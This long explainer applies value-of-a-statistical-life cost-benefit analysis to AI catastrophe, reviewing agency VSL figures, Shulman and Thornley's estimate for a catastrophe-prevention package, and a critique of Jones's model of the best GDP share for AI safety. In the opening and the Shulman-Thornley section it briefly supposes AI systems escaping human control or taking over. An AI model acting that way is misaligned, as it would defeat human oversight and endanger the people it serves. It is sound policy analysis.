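# Government cost-benefit analysis of preventing AI catastrophe using the value of a statistical life

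## How governments put a money value on preventing deaths

Cost-benefit analysis compares all the costs and benefits of a policy in money, usually to see whether the benefits exceed the costs. Governments apply it to road safety, drinking water, air pollution and food, where the main benefit is often fewer deaths, so they need a figure for what preventing a death is worth. The United States uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total amount a group would pay for small cuts in risk that prevent one death among them on average. In recent years, economists and philosophers have applied the same method to AI catastrophe, an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers who take that possibility seriously have in mind AI systems that escape human control, or people who use AI to build weapons. The calculation can be useful even if both are unlikely,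 since agencies already regulate against risks as small as one in ten thousand a year.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets pollution rules in the United States. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page for the public, explains the reasoning behind the cost-benefit test. If a policy's total benefits exceed its costs, the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off, but nothing requires them to. EPA therefore treats the test as one input among several, alongside the distribution of gains and losses, ethics, enforceability and consistency with the law. Presidential orders still require agencies to compare costs and benefits for major regulations.

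### Willingness to pay

Most costs, such as equipment, staff time and higher prices, are already measured in money, but economists have to convert deaths into money. They do this using willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a benefit such as a lower risk of dying. This assumes that people are the best judges of their own welfare and that money they spend on safety cannot be spent on anything else. If so, the amount they would give up for a little more safety measures how much they value it.

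In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, as a measure of the output that society lost, according to the Department of Transportation (DOT) in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). This method put almost no value on preventing a retired person's death. DOT notes the widely held view that lost earnings understated the loss, because people do not value their family and friends mainly for what they earn.

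EPA illustrates the newer method with a group of 100,000 people who are each asked what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Suppose the average answer is $100. If everyone in the group got the reduction, one fewer of them would die that year, on average, and together they would have paid $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, which is the group's value of a statistical life (VSL). The same calculation works for one person. In DOT's example, a woman would pay $1,000 to lower her yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, and $1,000 divided by 1/10,000 is also $10 million.

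The division makes sense only if willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk reduction, so that the woman would pay $2,000 for a reduction twice as large and $5,000 for one five times as large. DOT accepts this assumption for small risks but warns that it no longer holds once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. Nobody on an ordinary salary could pay $5 million to remove a 50 percent chance of death.

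The VSL is not the price of anybody's life. EPA states that the figure does not estimate what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual, and it gives no guidance on how much to spend rescuing an identified person, such as a trapped miner. *Guidelines for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), a primer from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), tells analysts not to describe the VSL as the value of a person's life. The term "value of a statistical life" misleads people so often that EPA once proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", stated in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. With the same data and arithmetic, a VSL of $10 million would become $10 per person for each such chance, which sounds less like a mugger's demand for "your money or your life", a comparison EPA itself makes.

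### How economists measure it

A 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of dying has no market price, so economists have to infer its value from choices in which safety is one consideration among many, or ask people directly how much they value it.

Most of the evidence on the VSL comes from wages. Suppose workers in jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death earn $1,000 a year more than workers with similar schooling, experience and trade. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $10 million a year for bearing one extra expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. In practice, researchers take pay records for thousands of workers, match each worker to the death rate for his or her industry and occupation, and use regression to separate the effect of the risk of death on pay from the effects of other factors.

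That separation is the method's weak point, because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways that affect pay, and so do the people who hold them. A highly productive worker may accept less than he or she could earn in order to get a safer job, which hides the premium for danger. A worker who is unusually good at avoiding accidents may earn more in a dangerous job because of that skill, which exaggerates the premium. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life* follows the same workers over five rounds of data to remove the influence of each worker's fixed traits. It finds that ignoring differences between workers inflated the VSL, while better measures of job risk raised it. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reviews the wider literature and finds a similar pattern. Following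 workers over time reduced the bias from unobserved ability but drew attention to other biases, and the estimates have faced persistent problems of credibility. Workers also may not know the risks they run, in which case their pay cannot show how much they value avoiding them.

Some critics doubt that employers pay a wage premium for dangerous work. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, finds the economist Peter Dorman's case against this premium convincing but acknowledges that both men may be wrong.

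Economists also study what people pay for smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars. However, a purchase shows only that the buyer was willing to pay at least the price. Sales data can't distinguish someone who would have paid $300 for a $40 helmet from someone who would have paid $41.

Surveys avoid much of this. Researchers describe a risk, state its size, and ask people what they would pay to reduce it or which of several options they would choose. They can ask about any risk, including ones for which no market exists, and can give respondents the right probabilities. But respondents don't actually have to pay what they say they would. They also tend to react too little to the size of the risk, and DOT observes that their answers have not consistently risen in proportion to it. If people offer $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 and $150 for a cut twice as large, their VSL is $10 million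 by the first answer and $7.5 million by the second, so a researcher can change the result by choosing which question to ask.

In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations*, Aldy and Viscusi (2025) prefer evidence from wages, particularly for deaths from injury, but think surveys can be useful for cancer and other long illnesses. Deaths from an AI catastrophe don't fit either category well.

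If critics of wage studies are right and every such study were dropped, EPA's standard figure would fall by roughly two fifths. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind that figure. Twenty-one come from wages and range from $1.3 million to $30 million in 2022 dollars. The other five come from surveys, range from $2.7 million to $8.5 million, and average about $6.2 million, compared with EPA's central value of $10.7 million for the whole set. The reduction would matter in a close decision about, say, truck brakes, but it is modest compared with the uncertainties that come with AI.

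### The values in use

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page it updates yearly. The figure is based on a 2013 review. On the advice of five economists, DOT considered only recent wage studies that used the federal census of fatal workplace injuries, because the census counts all such deaths, while earlier data relied on samples. It found fifteen studies and dropped six, two of them because their results were implausibly high. The remaining nine gave an average of $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, which DOT has since raised to reflect growth in prices and real incomes.

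HHS values each death prevented in 2026 at $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) derives these figures from a literature review that gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, adjusted for inflation and income growth since then. HHS assumes that the amount people will pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, so the values keep rising in future years, and the central estimate reaches $15.6 million for deaths prevented in 2035.

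The DOT and HHS figures are within one percent of each other, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem because they rest partly on the same evidence. The review behind the HHS figure drew on both surveys and wage studies, and three of those wage studies are also among the nine DOT used. The HHS range is a better guide to how uncertain the value is, and its top is more than three times its bottom.

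EPA's $10.7 million is lower partly because it is based on studies from 1974 to 1991, which the agency concedes may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. EPA has recently moved away from such valuation for air pollution, one of its main fields. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets pollution limits.

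Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on regulatory cost-benefit analysis, leaves the choice of VSL to the agencies, and their choices have differed for years. In 2009, DOT used $6.0 million and EPA used nearly $7.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The report also gives an example of how an agency uses the figure. After several fatal train crashes, Congress ordered railways to install automatic train controls on certain lines. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated how many deaths the controls would prevent over twenty years, multiplied that number by $6 million, and got a benefit of between $175 million and $269 million from preventing deaths alone.

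### From one life to a whole population

The calculation for a catastrophe has the same structure, with one more step at the front:

benefit = risk reduction × share of people killed × population × VSL × discount factor

The risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which a programme lowers the probability of catastrophe. A fall from 1 percent to 0.99 percent counts the same as a fall from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent, because both are reductions of 0.01 percentage points, even though the first cuts the risk by only 1 percent and the second halves it. Multiplying the risk reduction by the share of people killed and by the population gives the expected number of lives saved. In an example from EPA's Science Advisory Board (SAB), a panel of outside experts, lowering the average American's yearly risk of death by one in a million, in a population of 310 million, saves 310 statistical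 lives. Multiplying by the VSL converts lives saved into dollars. The discount factor, a number between zero and one, then reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. For a benefit t years away at a yearly discount rate of r, it equals 1/(1 + r)^t. At 3 percent, one of the rates in the 2003 version of Circular A-4, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74 percent of its undiscounted value.

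Suppose a US programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. The programme would save 0.0001 × 340 million = 34,000 lives in expectation. At the central HHS value of $14.1 million each, those lives are worth about $479 billion before discounting. A government that accepted these inputs could spend up to that amount on the programme and still pass the cost-benefit test. The limit would be about $224 billion with the low HHS value and $731 billion with the high one.

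The $479 billion figure is less startling per person. It values a 1 in 10,000 reduction in each American's risk of death at $1,410, and HHS uses a reduction of the same size to explain the VSL. The total includes no extra value for preventing the loss of the country itself.

The 34,000 lives differ from the lives in a pollution rule, however. When a regulation slightly reduces the risk to millions of people whose deaths are largely independent, the number of deaths it prevents will probably be close to the expected number. The AI programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, so no possible outcome saves 34,000 people.

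Reasonable people can dispute every input to the example, as well as some considerations for which the formula has no term:

- how far a given amount of money lowers the probability of catastrophe;
- what share of the population the catastrophe would kill;
- whether a VSL drawn from small, everyday risks fits an event of this kind, and whether to count years of life instead of lives, using the value of a statistical life year (VSLY);
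- whose lives belong in the population, since the example leaves out foreigners and future generations;
- whether deaths that occur together should weigh more than the same number of separate deaths;
- which discount rate to apply, and how soon the catastrophe might come;
- what it is worth to delay an irreversible step in order to learn more first.

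## Shulman and Thornley's estimate for a package of catastrophe prevention

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of civilisation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He studied asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, but set aside superintelligent machines because he thought it would take decades of further science for them to become a real threat. Parson (2007), in a long review of the book called *The Big One*, explains its main tool, "inverse cost-benefit analysis". This method divides the government's yearly spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss if the disaster happened. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, the government should probably spend more.

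Posner put the loss from an asteroid that killed everyone at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000. He reached that value by cutting the usual one a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, and Parson rejects all of his reasons for doing so. Parson also objects more generally that the method compares spending with the whole expected loss instead of the part that the spending would remove. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however large the loss.

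Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) came closer to meeting that objection by estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. But it counted all future human lives among the benefits, which no agency does when it evaluates a road barrier.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether a package of measures against AI catastrophe, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would pass the standard cost-benefit test for the United States, counting only American lives. When they issued the chapter as a working paper in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Thornley worked at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They think this method justifies spending much more than governments now do, without any appeal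 to future generations.

### The risk to each American

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Nothing like that has ever happened, so they can't use historical frequencies, and they take their main probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020). Over the next hundred years, Ord puts the risk at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The AI figure is the product of a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Treating the three risks as independent, Shulman and Thornley combine them as follows:

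chance of no catastrophe in a century = 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

risk per century ≈ 17 percent

risk per decade = 1 − 0.83^(1/10) ≈ 1.85 percent

The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has at least a 5/9 × 1.85 ≈ 1.03 percent risk of dying in one. About 6 percent of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which lowers the risk to roughly 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

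The three inputs measure slightly different things. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover that left most people alive but permanently powerless could count towards his 10 percent without killing 5 billion people, so 10 percent may be too high an estimate of the risk of that many deaths. As Shulman and Thornley point out, the pandemic figure is probably too low, because a pandemic could kill billions and still leave survivors who recover. They assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, although Shulman thinks a severe nuclear winter is less likely than the estimate they cite implies.

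None of this changes the dollar figures, which depend only on the risk reduction. The starting risk helps readers check whether the assumed reduction is believable.

The assumption that every decade is equally dangerous also matters, because claiming the same reduction is much bolder if the risk this decade is lower. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85 percent risk, but it would halve a 0.2 percent risk. Shulman and Thornley concede that the critical period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away, though they add that people will probably be better prepared by then. Their views on timing are close to the results of a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming workers at every task by 2059. That would put much of the AI risk after 2035. But they also note that AI progress had recently exceeded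 almost all expectations, and an earlier arrival would move more of the risk into the current decade.

### What the package costs

Most of the money would go to biology. Shulman and Thornley build up the cost from these parts:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion | 55% |
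| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 38% |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | under 1% |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| Total | $319.6 billion | |

The biodefence plans include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. The observatory would monitor waterways and wastewater for signs of a spreading pathogen, and would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, how neural networks work internally, and the rules and institutions that should govern AI. Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion.

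### What the package is worth

They assume that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they imagine an enormous set of worlds that vary in whatever is uncertain about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This restates the number more vividly but gives no evidence for it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they have. The rest is arithmetic:

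0.1 percentage points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points off each American's risk of death

0.055 percent × 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved in expectation

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million figure is the bottom of DOT's 2021 range for the VSL. The 7 percent rate is the higher of two discount rates that the White House's regulatory review office told agencies to use. Even so, the benefits are about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and that share, worth $517 billion, exceeds the cost by itself.

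Shulman and Thornley's risk reduction is ten times as large as the one in the first section's worked example, but their estimate is only a third higher than that example's $479 billion. This is because they use half the VSL and assume that four in nine Americans would survive, and because discounting removes about half the value. Their survival assumption alone would lower the worked example's figure to $266 billion.

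Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious. They think the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, not 0.1. With that figure, DOT's main 2021 VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger risk reduction, which is the input with the least support. It multiplies the benefits by five, while the higher VSL and the lower discount rate together multiply them by about two and a half.

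Shulman and Thornley also check the result against a standard from health care, where economists often put a price on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or one year of life in full health. American researchers frequently use a threshold of $50,000 per QALY. That figure dates from the mid-1990s, and they argue that inflation and economic growth would have raised it above $100,000 by now. They estimate that Americans in 2033 will have about 14.6 billion years left to live. At $100,000 a year, and with the other cautious inputs unchanged, the package is worth about $412 billion, only 3 percent more than it would cost. The margin is this small because $100,000 a year comes to little more than $4 million per American life. At $50,000 a year, the package as a whole would fail the test, though they believe that many of its parts would still pass.

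### The result with current values

The central HHS value for 2026, $14.1 million, is twice the VSL in the cautious calculation. Changing only that input gives:

| VSL | Benefits | Benefits ÷ $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million (original) | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| $6.6 million (HHS low, 2026) | $609 billion | 1.5 |
| $14.1 million (HHS central, 2026) | $1.30 trillion | 3.3 |
| $21.5 million (HHS high, 2026) | $1.98 trillion | 5.0 |

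HHS projects a value of $15.6 million for each death prevented in 2035, which is roughly when the calculation places the benefits. Using that value would make the central ratio about 3.6. The costs should rise with inflation too, but rounding them up from $319.6 billion to $400 billion already allows for a 25 percent increase.

### What this shows about AI

Shulman and Thornley give no separate risk reduction for AI, so these ratios apply only to the package as a whole. The package would still pass if the AI spending achieved nothing, provided the other measures delivered the full 0.1 points. AI research could also deliver most of the reduction for $10 billion of the $400 billion. In that case AI research would be an excellent investment and the other measures poor ones, which the average ratio would not show.

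The best evidence in the chapter is about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, so the measures would have to cut a yearly risk of 1 percent by about a fifth to justify their cost. Whether they would is a matter of judgment, but that judgment doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. This argument, which does not involve AI, covers nearly 94 percent of the package's cost.

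The same inputs can at least be used to calculate how much the AI spending would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. If a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending breaks even by reducing risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. With the central HHS value for 2026, 1 in 130,000 is enough. Ord's 10 percent risk from AI, spread evenly over the century, is about 1.05 percent per decade, so at the original values the spending would need to remove roughly 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. That is a small requirement for anyone who accepts Ord's estimate, but someone who thought the risk this decade was 0.01 percent would need the same $10 billion to remove about 15 percent of it.

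The $10 billion total may also leave out the largest cost. Shulman and Thornley write that avoiding an AI disaster probably requires cautious deployment of advanced systems as well as research. Slower deployment would delay useful products and perhaps medical advances, and the total doesn't include the cost of that delay. Parson similarly criticized Posner for dropping his quantitative framework when discussing the main responses to bioterrorism, which were restrictions on research and civil liberties and are hard to price.

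### Which assumptions are cautious

Several of Shulman and Thornley's inputs lower the benefit-cost ratio, including the low VSL, the high discount rate and the rounded-up cost. Their timing also lowers it, because they charge the whole $400 billion at the start and count the benefits only at the end of the decade. If the government paid $40 billion at the end of each year, the cost today at a 7 percent discount rate would be about $281 billion, and the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. They also leave out foreign lives and every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people.

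The ten-year period they chose is probably cautious as well. Discussing tsunami defences in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) writes that analysts must compare yearly costs with yearly expected losses, not total losses. Shulman and Thornley follow this rule by comparing ten years of spending with ten years of risk. But vaccine designs and research results from this decade could keep lowering the risk in the next, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

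Shulman and Thornley give no source for the two $10 billion figures. They also assume, without argument, that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else. This seems doubtful for a nuclear war in which the United States was a main target, and the assumption probably understates the benefits.

The result depends most on the asserted risk reduction, and the cautious inputs can't make up for a large error in it. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $161 billion, which is half of even the package's unrounded cost.

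### Replies to the paper

When Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online, Ord, whose risk estimates they had used, liked the project but doubted that the numbers were strong enough. His main objection was that cost-benefit analysis should test each additional piece of spending. If a whole package passes only narrowly and its parts vary widely in quality, the weaker parts must fail the test, and the government should fund a smaller package.

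Shulman and Thornley themselves give a reason to take this objection seriously by pointing out that measures against the same danger overlap. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and an observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25. Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would have to address Ord's objection, but replied that the draft's inputs were deliberately cautious and that each part would plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. He then added the paragraph with the ratio above 20. This answers the complaint about a narrow margin, but the ratio is an average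 for the package, so it can't show that every part is worth funding.

Ord also pointed out that the argument is weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the American population and, by his rough figures, a VSL about a fifth as high, so the same package would bring it only one twenty-fifth of the benefits. Thornley answered that countries could share the costs. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they benefit everyone involved. Thornley found some encouragement in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, because the United States stood to gain from it even if it acted alone.

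In a third disagreement, Ord observed that analysts usually frown on basing large funding decisions on guesses. Thornley answered that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But it is hard to know whether the estimate is unbiased, because nobody has a record of prevented catastrophes to check it against. Another reader said the 0.1-point assumption most needed further work.

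A policy advocate who had worked in government thought a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 would not persuade officials, given overheads and the tendency of public projects to go wrong. The advocate suggested that 3 to 1 would be reasonable and 5 to 1 would be good. The package exceeds 3 to 1 with the central HHS value of a statistical life for 2026, and exceeds 5 to 1 with Shulman and Thornley's less cautious inputs.

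The commenter most familiar with American cost-benefit practice argued that it offers more tools than the paper uses, most of which would strengthen the paper's case. The commenter relied on a draft revision of Circular A-4 published three weeks after the paper went online. The draft set a discount rate of 1.7 percent for the first thirty years, which would raise the cautious ratio from 1.6 to about 2.7. It also allowed agencies to count effects on foreigners in some circumstances, consider future generations, and give extra weight to avoiding very bad outcomes.

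The same commenter doubted that catastrophe probabilities from forecasting websites and researchers worried about these risks would survive public comment, White House review and the lawsuits that follow most major rules. The commenter suggested break-even analysis, which calculates how much a policy must reduce risk for its benefits to equal its costs, so the agency does not have to defend a single estimate. The $400 billion package would break even if it reduced risk by about 0.06 percentage points with the original cautious inputs, or 0.03 with the central HHS value for 2026.

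## Jones's model of the best share of national income to spend

Break-even analysis can show whether a programme of a given size is worth its cost, but not how large the programme should be. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, addresses the question of size in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates what share of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total yearly output, the United States should spend to lower the risk that AI kills everyone. His central case calls for 15.8 percent a year for ten years. He concludes that at least 1 percent is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

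A mismatch of units in Jones's model makes safety spending seem about ten times cheaper than it is. With consistent units, the central case justifies no spending, although a programme that reduced risk more cheaply could still be worthwhile.

The figures here come from version 0.5 of the paper, dated 17 March 2025. Jones's January version and August slides have the same central results. The paper later became a chapter in a book on the economics of transformative AI. Jones places the danger in the next decade in the working paper, but in "the next decade or two" in the chapter's abstract.

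### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but the pandemic changed his mind. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3 percent, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on ordinary activity. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. If Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a 0.3 percent risk, a similar sacrifice for AI does not seem absurd.

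Jones doesn't want to rely much on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. Also, 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions. The comparison leaves out any deaths that the precautions prevented, which were the benefit gained from the lost output.

The VSL gives him a better starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. In 2020, Jones and two co-authors used similar reasoning to estimate that Americans would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of them.

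But $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of it, they would pay at most $10,000. Jones built his model to account for this.

### The choice between consumption and safety

The model has one representative person, who receives an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the first period, which lasts about ten years, there is a single chance δ(x) that everyone dies. More safety spending makes that chance smaller. A person who survives goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to make the following sum as large as possible:

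u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, and β is the discount factor for later life. Spending on safety lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best level of spending, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would bring no gain:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Economists call this the first-order condition. The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, and multiplying it by βV gives the value of that fall.

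Jones then rearranges the condition to get a share of income. Multiplying both sides by x, and dividing both by u′(c) × c, gives x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then x/c equals s/(1 − s), so:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life relative to consumption

The effectiveness term is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The other two terms are the remaining probability of extinction and the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of their consumption.

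For a rough answer, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a value of life of 180 times yearly consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The best share is therefore about 1.8 percent of GDP. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that doubling the safety budget would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent. Jones calls this value plausible but gives no evidence for it, and he puts a question mark after it in his equation.

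### The risk function and the central case

The rough answer treats effectiveness as fixed, although it must change as spending grows and the easier work runs out. Jones therefore specifies how the risk responds to any amount of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk, and α determines how quickly the removable part falls as spending rises. Since nobody has an intuition about α, Jones sets it by asking what fraction, ξ, of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem.

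| Input | Central case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that is removable (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

In the central case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5 percent.

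Jones assumes that each dollar of lost consumption hurts more as people become poorer, so halving a person's consumption makes the next dollar four times as valuable. Jones also reduces the value of life because the danger is ten years away. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left by then, so $10 million becomes $7.5 million. Together with discounting at about 1 percent a year, this lowers the value of life from 180 times yearly consumption to roughly 120 times.

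Jones solves the model numerically and then changes one input at a time:

| Case | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
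| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Giving some weight to future people raises the central figure to 29.5 percent. The best share falls if spending is less effective than in the central case, because consuming the money is then better. It also falls if spending is more effective, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the risk reduction.

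### When the best amount is zero

Every case in the table calls for more than 5 percent of GDP, but Jones also works out when the right amount is nothing. This happens if even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption. By his approximation, the condition is:

ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here is what people would give up to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, it is 1 percent × 50 percent × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one, so some spending is worthwhile. If the removable share of the risk were one-fifth as large, or a year's GDP were one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

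In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend depends on the value of life and on the size of the risk multiplied by how effectively spending reduces it. Neither a low risk nor pessimism about safety research is therefore enough to settle the question. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.2 percent but easy to remove could favour more spending than someone who thinks it is 2 percent and nearly impossible to reduce.

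### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

In the central case, none of the spending passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending a year's GDP would cost the average American about $85,000 and lower their risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000. The first dollars do slightly better than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents in benefits each.

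The recommended budget also costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person.

The model gives a different answer because its two parts measure income over different periods. In the risk function, income means income over the whole ten-year period, so a year's GDP is a tenth of it, and all ten years of safety spending help to lower the risk. In the value-of-life term, 120 is a multiple of one year's consumption. The model therefore compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. By Jones's own approximation, people would pay at most 60 percent of a single year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk, yet the same approximation implies spending about 40 percent of GDP in each of ten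 years to eliminate only part of it.

For the units to match, the value of life has to be expressed as a multiple of ten years' consumption, which makes it 12 instead of 120. The factor T then drops out of the condition for zero spending, and the left side of that condition falls from 3 to 0.3. The best budget becomes zero in the central case and in every other row of the table, though only just in the row where spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk.

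This does not show that governments should spend nothing on AI safety. The rough formula needs the same correction, and with 18 in place of 180 it gives 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. With the other central inputs unchanged, the full model justifies some spending if spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 81 percent of the removable risk. But the best share never rises much above 2 percent of GDP a year, however effective the spending is. Jones's figure of 1 percent is therefore still possible, but only if risk reduction is considerably cheaper than he assumes.

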